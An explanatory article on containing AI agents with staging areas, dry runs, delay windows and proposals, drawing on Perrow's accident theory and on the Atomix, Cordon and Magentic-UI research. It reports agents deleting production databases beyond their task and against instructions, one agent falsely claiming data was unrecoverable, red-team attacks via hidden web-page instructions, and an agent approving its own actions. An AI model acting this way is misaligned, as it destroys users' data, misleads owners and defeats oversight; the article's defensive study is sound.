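# Slack, staging, dry runs and delays as containment for AI agents

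## What are slack, staging, dry runs, delays and proposals?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling software tools. It can search a database, edit a file, pay a bill or send an email, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Willison's *Building effective agents* quotes Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic, who define agents as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". They contrast agents with simpler systems, in which the models follow a path that a programmer set in advance.

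Because an agent acts through software, a bad decision can become a deleted database or a sent payment within seconds. Slack, staging, dry runs, delays and proposals all separate the decision from its consequence, so that a person or another program has a chance to catch the mistake. Slack is the general idea, which comes from the study of industrial accidents. The other four are ways of building it into agent software.

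### Tool calls and effects

A tool call is a single request by an agent to a program, for example to write a file, query a database or send an email. An effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the agent, in stored data or in the world. Refunding a customer's order has an effect, while looking up the order has practically none.

Effects differ in how far they can be remedied afterwards. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a holiday. If the flight falls through, the agent can cancel the hotel for a fee. This is a compensation, a second action that makes up for an earlier effect without erasing it. The confirmation email is an irreversible effect because nobody can take it back once it has left the system.

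In most agent software, a tool call's effects have already happened by the time the call returns. According to *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), today's agent runtimes (the programs that sit between the model and its tools) handle a tool call much as ordinary software handles a request to a server. The runtime checks the request, runs it on the real system and passes the answer back to the model. This is largely for convenience, since payment and email services already work this way and are easy to plug in, and the model needs the answer to plan its next step.

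The runtime handles call 17 and then call 18, but it keeps no record of the job as a whole, so there is no "refund job" that it could hold back or throw away. Mohammadi and colleagues write that common orchestrators, the programs that schedule an agent's steps, also treat a tool's effect as final once the tool returns. Many of them can restore a saved checkpoint after a failure, but this resets the agent's memory and does nothing about an email that has already gone out. Some effects are also immediate. In *Tools Give Models Hands*, petermccannstrain reports that a delete call made by a coding agent at a company called PocketOS in April 2026 destroyed the production database immediately.

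### Perrow's account of coupling

People worried about systems that react this directly long before there were AI agents. The sociologist Charles Perrow began working on the problem in 1979, when he was advising the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, and published the result in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984).

Coupling is how quickly and directly a fault in one part of a system passes to the next. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* describes a tightly coupled system as one where the work can't wait, the steps come in one fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff. In a loosely coupled system, people can postpone a step, change the order or use another method. Such a system has slack, meaning spare time, copies or steps that give people a chance to notice a fault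 before it spreads.

In *The paradox of progress*, Tilcsik explains the difference by comparing two dinners. Thanksgiving has a fixed date, one turkey and usually one oven, so a cook who ruins the turkey can't postpone the meal. A weeknight spaghetti dinner leaves more room for error, because the cook can make the sauce a month early and freeze it.

In Perrow's list, loosely coupled systems often have buffers by luck, while tightly coupled ones have only the buffers that designers put in on purpose. This difference matters a lot for agents. When a clerk types in refunds by hand, the job takes all afternoon, and a colleague may walk past and ask why the amounts look so large. Nobody planned that slack, and it disappears when an agent does the job, so the shop has to build in any slack it wants.

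Perrow was concerned about both tight coupling and interactive complexity. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned interactions between parts, producing sequences of events that people can't see or can't immediately understand. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when a part fails, the damage spreads but everyone understands what happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or delay a mistaken decision.

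Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are the dangerous ones. Complexity makes a fault hard to understand, and tight coupling leaves little time to understand it. At Three Mile Island, four failures combined to produce readings that were correct but misleading, though operators could easily have handled any one of the failures alone. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse. Over half the core melted, and *Accidents, Normal* credits the insight of someone who arrived about two hours in with preventing a worse accident. Software can leave far less time. Tilcsik mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost nearly half a billion dollars in half an hour because of a glitch.

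Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, even if they are rare. He proposed making the interactions simpler or the coupling looser, and abandoning some systems whose worst case is too terrible. He acknowledged that tight coupling often makes systems faster and more economical, and noted that Canada's reactors were reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient.

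### Can anyone measure coupling?

The main objection to normal accident theory is that coupling is hard to measure, which makes the theory hard to test. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that its concepts are so ill-defined that it is unclear what the theory covers. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that Perrow's chart, which rates whole industries by complexity and coupling, doesn't match their accident records. The chart puts nuclear weapons and aircraft in the high-risk area, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and commercial aircraft have a remarkably low accident rate. Mining sits fairly low on the chart but has always been dangerous.

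There is also a suspicion of circularity, and Perrow raised it himself. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he conceded that he may have inferred the degree of coupling partly from a rough idea of how often each kind of system has accidents. A theory built that way will of course fit the accidents it started from. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, go further and conclude that it doesn't appear to be. No clean record, however long, rules out a normal accident tomorrow, and an analyst can draw the boundary of "the system" so that a given accident counts or doesn't. (They would still teach it to designers.)

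The best reply is to look at actual designs instead of classifying industries. Some researchers had cited air traffic control against Perrow as a complex, tightly coupled system that still runs safely. Leveson and colleagues answer that its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the airspace into sectors with limited, controlled handoffs and by keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it endangers anyone. If so, the example supports Perrow, because the system's slack keeps it safe.

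Measurement is also possible, though few people have tried it. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 American oil refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship (p = .01) between reliability and the resources available to a plant, which he ties to coupling. His earlier work, as Sammarco summarises it in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, found that refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases, fires and explosions. This support is real but narrow. Wolf's complexity index works only for refineries, and a plant with resources to spare may simply be better run.

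There is even less evidence from software. Perrow left software off his chart. Sammarco had 32 people operate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system, and the complex versions scored worse for predictability, observability and usability. Sammarco measured complexity as users perceive it, but did not measure coupling or accidents.

Coupling is easier to assess in AI agents than it was in the systems Perrow studied. Anyone who can read the code can check whether a call can wait, whether a spare copy of the data exists, and whether anything stands between a request and its effect. Interactions remain hard to assess, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions. The theory gives a reason to want gaps but can't predict how many accidents a gap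 will prevent, so the four patterns need their own evidence.

### A refund job with no gap

Suppose a pricing bug at an online shop has overcharged 200 customers, and a manager tells the support agent to refund them, correct the ledger and email everyone affected. Real support agents already work under rules for refunds. Under skills.sh's *Agent Tool Definition*, an agent can immediately refund purchases up to 30 days old, but for purchases 30 to 45 days old it must draft the refund and wait for a human.

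Suppose each customer paid $80, of which $8 was the overcharge. The order table has a column for each figure, and the agent reads the wrong one. It calls the payment service 200 times and refunds $80 each time, paying out $16,000 instead of the $1,600 the shop owed. The service accepts every request because no refund exceeds what the customer paid. The agent then writes 200 ledger entries using the amounts the payment service returned, and sends 200 emails quoting the same amounts. At one second per call, the job takes ten minutes.

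The error is hard to detect because all the records agree. A bookkeeper who compares the ledger with the payments will find a perfect match, because one came from the other. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar cascade in systems of several agents, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input and human operators struggle to detect the chain of errors. A single agent can also cause such a cascade by reusing its own earlier results. The remedy is unpleasant, since it means asking 200 people to return money that the shop has just confirmed to them in writing.

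### What containment means

Reading the wrong column is only one possible cause of that $16,000. The manager might have written "refund the orders" but meant only the overcharge. Or an attacker might have planted an instruction in a support ticket telling any AI that reads it to issue full refunds. The payments, ledger entries and emails would look the same in all three cases.

Containment means limiting the damage of a wrong action whatever its cause, whether an error, a misread instruction or planted text. Dulac and colleagues compare it to fitting lifeboats, which shipbuilders can do without predicting every way a ship might sink. Similarly, a shop that holds refunds for inspection needs someone to notice that $16,000 is too much, but it doesn't need a list of all the ways an agent can go wrong.

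This differs from making the agent more reliable. A better model is worth having because it will misread the column less often, but a misreading will do just as much damage when it happens. Reliability is also different from safety, and Leveson and colleagues find the two confused throughout the older debate about accidents. An agent that carries out the manager's badly worded instruction without error all 200 times is perfectly reliable, but it still overpays by $14,400.

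Containment also differs from taking permissions away. An agent with no access to payments can't overpay anyone, but it can't refund anyone either. Permissions determine which kinds of action an agent may take, and each call in the refund job was of a permitted kind. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates an outage by reading logs that happen to contain a secret key. It then summarises the logs and prepares a message to the team's chat channel. Each step is reasonable on its own, so catching the leak requires someone to review the steps together before the message goes out.

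### The same job with each of the four patterns

Each pattern needs a reviewer and a gate. The reviewer is the person, rule or second model that decides whether a held action goes ahead, and the gate is the point in the software where that action proceeds or stops.

A staging area holds an agent's changes where the agent can see them but they don't yet affect anyone else. The agent corrects a private copy of the ledger, while the payments and emails wait in the outbox, the part of the staging area that holds outward actions until release. The reviewer sees a $16,000 batch and discards it. If the figures had been right, the reviewer would have triggered the commit, which puts the held changes into effect. Pan (2026) likens this to version control, which programmers use to keep proposed code changes separate from the accepted version.

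A dry run reports what an action would do without performing it. The agent runs the whole job in dry-run mode and produces 200 lines such as "would refund $80", which the reviewer reads before allowing the real run. This only works if every tool has a dry-run mode, and Pan argues that developers should redesign any tool without one before an agent uses it in production.

A delay window is a set time between the decision to act and the effect, during which someone can cancel the action. For example, if the agent orders refunds on Monday morning and the money leaves on Tuesday morning, somebody in the shop's finance team can check the queue on Monday afternoon and cancel any mistaken refunds before they are paid.

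A proposal is a written description of an action or result that has no effect until someone or something else accepts it. For example, a refund agent can work without a payment tool. It writes a list of customers with an amount and a reason for each, and a finance clerk or a separate program makes the payments that pass review. This is close to taking away the agent's permission to make payments, except that approved refunds still happen.

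| Pattern | What it holds | What the reviewer sees | What releases it | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staging area | Data changes in a private copy; payments and messages in the outbox | The finished batch: changed ledger lines, queued refunds, drafted emails | The reviewer's commit | Effects of any tool that bypasses the staging area |
| Dry run | The real run, until the reviewer has read the report | A forecast of each effect | An order to start the real run | A real run that departs from the rehearsal |
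| Delay window | An action already decided on, for a set time | A queue of pending actions and a deadline | The clock, unless someone cancels | A mistake that nobody notices in time |
| Proposal | The action itself, which the agent has no means to carry out | A written description, with reasons | Acceptance, after which someone or something else acts | An error that the description leaves out |

None of the four can stop a wrong action that the reviewer approves. If nobody reviews the action, a staged batch or a proposal waits, so the shop loses time and customers are kept waiting, but with a delay window the money goes out when the window ends.

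The patterns also leave some of the coupling in place. Leveson and colleagues note that engineers distinguish several kinds, including time coupling and data coupling. A gap loosens the time coupling, but the emails still take their amounts from the refunds, so a reviewer who checks only that the two agree will approve the error.

Perrow warns that safety devices are parts too, and can fail or interact like any other. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. Dulac and colleagues recount that at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium fitted as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and led to a partial meltdown. A gap in agent software adds a new way to fail, because circumstances can change during the wait. Suppose the agent had the amounts right and the refunds are sitting in the outbox over a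 weekend. On Saturday one customer complains to her bank, and the bank reverses the charge. Her refund is now stale, meaning that it is based on circumstances that have since changed, and a reviewer who releases the batch on Monday will pay her twice.

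## Which actions need to be held back?

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car rental firms. The agent did this with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Press accounts differ on which credential the agent used, what it was working on and how much data was recovered, so it is better to start with the accounts by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and by Railway.

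### What happened at PocketOS

In Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor, an AI programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a second copy of the company's system for trying out changes. When it found a credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk space where Railway keeps a customer's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It sent the delete request using an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, which it had found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane says the whole thing took nine seconds.

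Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave programs full access to the account, including the ability to delete production volumes. He writes that Railway has no narrower tokens, but Railway's statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project. It also concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

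TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS let the agent work with production-level access on live infrastructure. The token did allow that access, but according to both first-hand accounts, the agent found the token on the user's machine and had not been given it for the job.

When Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can write a plausible account of its behaviour whether or not the account is true. The agent sent the request even though its instructions warned against destructive commands.

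Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so Crane lost access to the backups along with the data. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people turned up to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes months of lost data and a 30-hour outage. But in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had been waiting for Railway to say whether it could recover the data, and the rental firms were already working again from the old copy.

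Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's message of 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all of it. Neither source identifies the copy Railway used, but it was likely one of the "disaster backups" that Abdelwahab says Railway keeps at another site for every customer.

### A staging environment is not a staging area

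PocketOS had a staging environment, a separate place to work where an agent's actions take effect at once. Such an environment protects production only as long as nothing inside it can reach production, and one stray token gave the agent that access. A staging area, in contrast, holds changes until somebody commits them.

Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their systems, also holds changes in a list. Customers can review the list and discard changes from it, and no change takes effect until they deploy it. The agent sent its request directly to Railway's API, the interface for programs, so the request skipped the list.

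The dashboard also had a delay window, which Abdelwahab describes in an earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. When a customer deletes a volume, Railway's software schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators. If someone cancels in that time, the software restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data. But the code in the post deletes the volume immediately if the request doesn't ask for a delay, or if the record of the user or of the change is missing. Abdelwahab doesn't say whether this happened with the April request. It is still an unfortunate default, because incomplete requests skip the delay.

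After the incident, Railway gave deletions through the API the same 48-hour window and delayed the deletion of backups too. It also promised to review how customers choose tokens. The new window is a good fix because nobody has to predict what an agent will do. Abdelwahab's claim that "this issue can't happen moving forward" is fair for deleted volumes, but it doesn't cover an agent that overwrites the records inside a volume.

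### The Replit deletion

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, something similar happened to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. He was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a software development platform. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent had deleted his production database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze in which he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the database, but it worked when he tried it.

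Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He also announced a mode in which the agent can plan and chat but not change anything.

In both cases the data was recoverable, but the owner had reason to think it wasn't. The agent told Lemkin that the data couldn't be recovered. In Crane's case, wiping a volume deletes its backups according to Railway's documentation, and the backups looked unavailable on the dashboard. An agent's own statement about whether an action can be undone is not good enough, and even official documentation can mislead.

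### Which pattern would have stopped them?

A delay window would have saved both databases if it had also covered the backups. Crane was writing publicly to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so 48 hours would have been ample. In the Replit case, the agent claimed that nothing could be restored, and an owner who believes such a claim may never look for the cancel button. The notice of a pending deletion should therefore come from the hosting company's software, not the agent.

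A staging area would have stopped the Replit deletion if the agent's commands had run on a private copy of the database, which is roughly what Masad's separation of databases does. At PocketOS, the outcome would have depended on where the staging area was. The agent sent its request from the command line with curl, a general-purpose program for web requests. A staging area in the agent's runtime, set up to hold calls to known tools such as "refund" or "send email", would have received only a shell command and quite possibly let it through. A staging area at Railway's end would have caught the deletion, because every request to delete a volume has to arrive there.

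Having an agent write proposals contains it only if it has no other way to act. Lemkin wanted this arrangement when he declared his freeze, but his agent could still change the production database, so the freeze depended on the agent obeying it. With read-only access, the agent could have done no worse than write a bad suggestion. Crane presumably thought his agent had no access to production, but even if PocketOS had told it to write proposals, it could still have found and used the token.

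A dry run is the least certain of the four. Railway's API could have reported that the volume held production data and backups, and Crane complains that it gave no such warning. But if the agent itself reads the report, and already believes that the deletion is a sensible repair, it may go ahead anyway. Crane also wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, but his suggestion of typing the volume's name has the same weakness, because an agent can type it. His other suggestions, approval by text message or email, are better, as long as the agent has no access to the phone or the inbox.

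### Can it be undone, and can it wait?

Holding every tool call for human approval would have stopped both deletions, but it would also make the refund agent useless, since a person would have to approve each of its 200 order lookups. So the shop needs a way to decide which calls to hold.

Mohammadi and colleagues classify effects by two questions in Atomix, their system for controlling when an agent's effects become final. One is whether a later action can undo the effect. The other is whether the runtime can put the effect off, or whether the tool has to act as soon as the agent calls it. The answers lead to four classes:

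- **Reversible** effects, such as changes to a database, happen immediately, and the runtime keeps a way to undo them.
- **Reversible at a cost** covers effects such as a refundable purchase. These also happen immediately, but undoing them leaves something behind, such as a cancellation fee.
- **Bufferable** effects, such as writing a local file, wait in temporary storage. The agent gets a message that the change is staged and carries on working.
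- **Irreversible** effects, such as emails and money transfers, wait at the gate. The agent gets a message that the call is in a queue.

The runtime later releases or discards the waiting effects, depending on whether the whole job goes through.

The refund job contains effects of every class, and slightly different versions of the same step can fall into different ones.

| Effect | Can the shop undo it? | Can it wait? | Class |
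|---|---|---|---|
| A working file that lists the 200 customers | Yes, by deleting it | Yes | Bufferable |
| Corrections to the ledger | Yes, with opposite entries | Yes | Reversible, or bufferable in a private copy |
| A refund as store credit | Yes, until the customer spends it, at some cost in goodwill | Yes | Reversible at a cost |
| A refund to a bank card | Only if the customer agrees to pay it back | Yes | Irreversible |
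| An email that states the amount | No | Yes | Irreversible |
| A live-chat reply that promises $80 | No | Hardly, because the customer is waiting | Irreversible, with no time for a queue |

The ledger appears under two classes because the developer can choose between them. Mohammadi and colleagues list file edits as reversible and local file writes as bufferable, though these can be the same action. Buffering is safer where possible, because other people can see a reversible effect as soon as it happens and may act on it before anyone undoes it. If the shop's accountant exports the ledger at noon and someone corrects the ledger at one o'clock, the export will still contain the error.

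The bank card refund is harder to classify. Mohammadi and colleagues count payments among the effects that nobody can undo, yet remark in the same sentence that a system can refund a charge. Both can be true, depending on who holds the money afterwards. A shop that charges a customer by mistake has the money and can return it, but a shop that refunds too much can only ask the customer to return the excess. Payments are therefore too varied to put in a single class.

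The live-chat reply can't be undone or delayed, and Atomix has no separate class for such actions. If the reply were held, the agent would be told it was queued, but the customer would be left waiting. A quick check before the reply is sent might still be practical. Otherwise, the shop can forbid the agent from promising amounts in chat.

### Who assigns the class?

In Atomix, a developer assigns the class when connecting a tool, in a short piece of code called an adapter. The adapter takes only about 17 lines per tool, and anyone can read it later. But the runtime enforces whatever class the adapter gives, even if it is wrong. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave an irreversible tool the wrong class, 300 of 500 messages that should have been held back went out, compared with none under the correct class.

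Labeling a reversible action as irreversible is a less serious mistake than the opposite. It delays the action unnecessarily, but someone will probably complain about the delay, whereas nobody complains about an irreversible action labeled reversible until it goes wrong.

Labelling whole tools works well for "send email", which always does the same thing, but badly for "run a shell command", which might list the files in a folder or delete a company's database. A fixed rule, like the 30-day limit on immediate refunds mentioned earlier, can help here because it can check the contents of a call as well as the name of the tool. If the rule runs in ordinary software outside the model, an attacker can't get an exception by writing something clever in a support ticket.

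However, a rule covers only what its writer thought of. The instruction that the PocketOS agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive commands in git, a version control program, so it didn't cover a request to delete a disk volume. The agent commented that deleting a volume was far worse than anything the rule named. The instruction was also just text in a prompt, with no software to block the call, and Crane concludes that enforcement belongs in the systems that receive the agent's requests.

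The remaining option is to let a second model assign the class. It can classify a call that no rule mentions by reading what the agent has been doing and working out what the call is for, though it can get the purpose wrong.

### Magentic-UI's action guard

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) combines a developer's labels with a model's judgement. Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft in which a person and a group of agents work together on tasks such as ordering food or collecting information from websites. Every action passes through an "action guard" before an agent carries it out.

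The developer gives each type of action one of three labels. Uploading a file is *always irreversible*, so the guard prompts the user to approve or refuse it. Scrolling is *never irreversible*, so it goes ahead. Clicking a button is *maybe irreversible*, since a click might open a menu or pay for a pizza. For these actions, the guard calls a language model as a judge.

The judge receives the proposed action together with the history of the task. Its prompt contains four questions:

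- Could the action have real consequences for the user's safety or security?
- Could it cause changes that are irreversible or complicated to undo?
- Does it affect data, privacy or the state of the system?
- Could it affect other people in any significant way?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the action needs approval. In the prompt's examples, clicking a button that submits a form or makes a purchase needs approval, while typing a harmless search query doesn't. When in doubt, the judge should ask for approval. It answers only yes or no, and the user is asked to approve the action only if it answers yes.

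This division of labour is sensible because the model can never let a file upload through without approval, and nobody has to approve scrolling. But the hard cases all go to the judge, whose instructions are vaguer than they look. Under them, code needs approval if it creates files "that were not approved", but harmless code that creates files doesn't. The judge has to decide from the history which description fits. That history can include text from websites the agent has visited, so an instruction that an attacker plants on a page may reach the judge as well as the agent.

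Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks on Magentic-UI, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents. None succeeded with the normal settings. Those settings also included a sandbox (a closed-off environment for the agent's programs) and a fresh browser with no saved logins, so we can't work out the judge's error rate from this result. When the researchers switched the protections off, they got an agent running GPT-4o to log into its own control page and approve its own actions. As with the PocketOS token, requiring approval gives little protection if the agent can get the access it needs to bypass it.

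The researchers also watched 12 people use the system. Six thought that adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need approval because it was low risk. Several wanted approvals for payments, and one each mentioned sending emails and signing up for subscriptions. People seem to judge whether an action needs approval more by its consequences than by its type, although observing 12 people in an hour-long session isn't enough to determine which actions should need it. Four participants also wanted a third option besides approving and refusing.

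### Risk tiers

The consequences matter even when two actions are equally irreversible. An email to one customer and an email to every customer are both impossible to take back, but a mistake in the second is much worse. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, advice from Amazon's cloud business, therefore sorts actions by impact as well as reversibility. It has three tiers:

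- **Autonomous:** low-risk, reversible actions, which the agent simply carries out.
- **Notify:** medium-risk actions, which go ahead while an operator is told about them.
- **Approve:** high-risk or irreversible actions, which wait for a person.

AWS recommends writing the tiers as policies that software enforces at a gateway between the agent and its tools, and filtering out forbidden actions automatically so that reviewers spend their time on the ambiguous ones. If a reviewer doesn't respond in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or end in a "safe default". For an irreversible action, that default usually has to be refusal. This is a vendor's advice on what a careful design might look like, and it includes no measurements of how well one works.

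The notify tier may offer little protection, because a notification doesn't hold the action back. If an agent refunds $80 to a bank card, the operator learns about it after the money has gone. Notification is useful when the operator can still intervene, as with Railway's 48-hour deletions, where administrators get an email while the data still exists.

The approve tier has the opposite problem. Read literally, "high-risk or irreversible" includes every email, so the refund job would need 200 approvals for its emails alone. The shop could instead ask for one approval of the whole batch. It could also decide that routine emails are harmless enough to send unreviewed, though the refund emails aren't.

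Setting a money limit for each call doesn't solve this either. Suppose the shop lets its agent pay any refund under $100 without approval. All 200 of the mistaken $80 refunds would still go through. The limit needs to apply to the whole job. If the gate stopped the agent once its refunds for the day reached $2,000, the correct job, which costs $1,600, would finish without interruption. The mistaken one would stop after 25 refunds, with $1,800 overpaid. The shop would lose much less, even if nobody had suspected a problem with the pricing column.

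### When the same action changes class

Deleting a file is reversible only if another copy exists that the same deletion can't reach, though many people would call it reversible because they are used to a recycle bin. Crane had backups, but they were on the volume that the agent deleted. A developer who knew only that Railway made backups might have labelled volume deletion as reversible and been wrong about what a customer could restore.

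Someone inside Railway who knew about the copies at another site would have given the deletion yet another label. Since Railway's change, the label also depends on timing, because a volume deletion is now reversible for 48 hours. After that, the customer's recovery again depends on a disaster backup.

Restoring a copy also rarely undoes a deletion completely. When Crane restored the three-month-old backup, his newest customers disappeared from PocketOS's database but remained in the records of Stripe, its payment company, which was still billing them. He expected the clean-up to take weeks. The later recovery presumably made that easier, but it couldn't undo the disruption to the rental firms on Saturday morning. By the definitions used here, restoring from an old backup is a compensation, and deletion with an old backup is at best reversible at a cost.

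Unlike a fixed label on the delete tool, a check made at the time of the call can take this into account. The gate could look for a backup that is less than a day old, is stored outside the volume and has passed a test restore. If it finds one, it can allow the deletion as reversible with some work or data loss. If it finds none, or the check itself fails, it should treat the deletion as irreversible and hold it.

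## How does a staging area hold an agent's work until it is accepted?

When the gate holds an action, the software must store it and give the agent a way to keep working in the meantime. Database designers faced much the same problem long before AI agents existed. A database groups related changes into a transaction, which it applies either completely or not at all. If a computer crashes after taking $50 out of one account and before adding it to another, the database restores the old balances.

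The database can roll back a transaction because it keeps the old balances, but it can't take back notes that a cash machine has already handed over. A system has to delay output that it can't undo, so the machine should pay out only after the transaction has committed. Some business software follows this rule with a "transactional outbox". The program saves an outgoing message in its own database, together with the change it reports, and a separate process sends the message later. Mohammadi and colleagues call this the closest thing in production software to holding back an agent's irreversible effects.

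The alternative to delay is a saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. In a saga, each step of a long job takes effect immediately, and the developer pairs it with a compensation, an action that undoes it. If the fourth step fails, the software runs the compensations for the first three in reverse order. But every step needs a compensation that works, and the shop has none for an excessive refund or an email.

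### How Cordon holds a whole task

Chen and colleagues designed Cordon, a research prototype, to treat a whole job as one unit, which ordinary runtimes don't do. Cordon replaces the function that the runtime uses to call tools with a wrapper that labels each call with its task. Everything with that label then waits for one decision, even if the agent works over several turns or retries a failed call.

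A change to a local file goes into a shadow copy of the agent's workspace. When the agent opens a file it has changed, it gets the changed version, so that it plans its next step from files that include its own work. Everyone else still gets the original.

Shell commands are harder to stage, because it's often impossible to tell from a command which files it will change. Cordon copies the workspace into a temporary folder, adds the changes staged so far, and runs the command there in a sandbox, which has no network access by default. It then checks which files the command created, changed or deleted, and stages those changes. Larger workspaces take longer to copy, so the prototype leaves out some folders whose contents change constantly.

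Outward actions, such as payments and messages, go into the outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content, whether anyone has approved the action and whether it has gone out. Each entry also has an idempotency key, a label that lets the software detect a repeated action, so that a restart after a crash doesn't send the same message twice.

Cordon also records which previous results each new result came from. In the earlier example of an agent investigating an outage, Cordon can trace the chat message back through the summary to the log that contains the secret key. A filter that searches outgoing messages for the key would miss it if the agent had rewritten or encoded it.

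Before anything becomes real, Cordon checks the shadow copy and the outbox together. Its conditions include the following:

- Nothing that comes from a secret may go to an unauthorised destination.
- Text from an untrusted source may not justify a change to a sensitive file, unless the check specifically allows it.
- Each approval covers one action, one destination and a limited time, so the agent can't reuse it for something else.

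If the task passes, Cordon commits it. If it fails, Cordon discards the shadow copy and cancels the outbox entries. It can also hold an action until someone approves it.

### The refund job in Cordon

Suppose the ledger is a spreadsheet in the agent's workspace. The agent reads the wrong column, as before, and requests 200 refunds of $80. The requests go into the outbox and never reach the payment service, so the agent gets no replies to copy the ledger amounts from and has to use the amounts it requested. It writes 200 entries in the shadow ledger, reads them back to check the total, and puts 200 emails in the outbox. The shop's accountant, who has the real ledger open, sees no change.

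The check may not catch the mistake, because the conditions above don't concern the size of a refund. The job leaks no secret, and the manager did authorise refunds. Chen and colleagues don't claim that Cordon can tell whether a task is correct, so it could well commit a $16,000 mistake.

However, one of their policies blocks a task that deletes too many files, and the shop could write a similar rule for money. If the refunds were staged as a batch, Cordon would add them up before paying any of them, so the $2,000 limit suggested earlier would stop the mistake before the shop lost anything. A person looking at the outbox would also have a good chance of noticing the total.

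If the amounts are right and the reviewer approves, Cordon writes a manifest listing everything it is about to change or send. It can then update the ledger as one unit. It can't send the 400 outbox entries as one unit because they go to outside services, so it has to track each one.

If the computer crashes halfway through, refunds that Cordon hasn't sent stay in the outbox. Cordon doesn't repeat a refund it may already have sent unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. If it can't determine whether the refund went through, it leaves a record for a person, who would have to check with the payment service. This is slower than retrying automatically, but it avoids paying someone twice.

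The example is also easier because the ledger is a local file. Cordon can roll back only local changes that go through its shadow copy. If the ledger were in an online accounting service, the corrections would have to wait in the outbox with the payments, and the agent couldn't read them back to check its work. To make that possible, the service would need to offer drafts, or the developer would have to build a private copy of the ledger.

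### Cordon's tests

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The workflows combined nine types of existing defence with five types of risk, such as leaking a secret, changing a sensitive file or deleting a large number of files. In one workflow, an agent investigating a checkout problem runs a seemingly routine helper command that also changes the settings for SSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. Cordon detects the changed file, which a guard that checks only the request would miss, and blocks it before the change takes effect.

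Without protection, the harmful effect went through in all 45 workflows, and Cordon stopped it in every one. Adapters modelled on existing defences, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped it in 14 workflows, detected it only after it had happened in 5, and missed it in 26.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Chen and colleagues built both the workflows and the adapters. Cordon's checks cover all five risks, and the adapters imitate the information available to each type of defence, so the comparison didn't test the real products. It does support the basic argument that some problems are visible only when the steps are viewed together. It doesn't show how Cordon would handle a problem nobody had written a check for, such as a refund from the wrong column.

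Tasks took 25.55 seconds on average without Cordon and moderately longer, 31.35 seconds, when a policy approved every risky action. They took 23.64 seconds when a policy rejected those actions, because rejection ends the task early. These figures include the wait for approval, but the decisions came from fixed policies, so the wait was much shorter than it would be if a busy manager had to decide.

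Cordon also reduced the amount of text the model processed by about a quarter. Chen and colleagues attribute the reduction to cutting off long unsafe runs. That explanation fits the rejected tasks better than the approved ones, which involved the fewest calls to the model.

Another test compared how well Cordon and Git clean up after a failed step. It used five scripted failures, with 15 trials in total for each method, and checked after each rollback whether the task could continue.

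| Method | Median time to roll back | Median time including the failed step and the check | Median differences left behind | Trials that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 178.95 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100.12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
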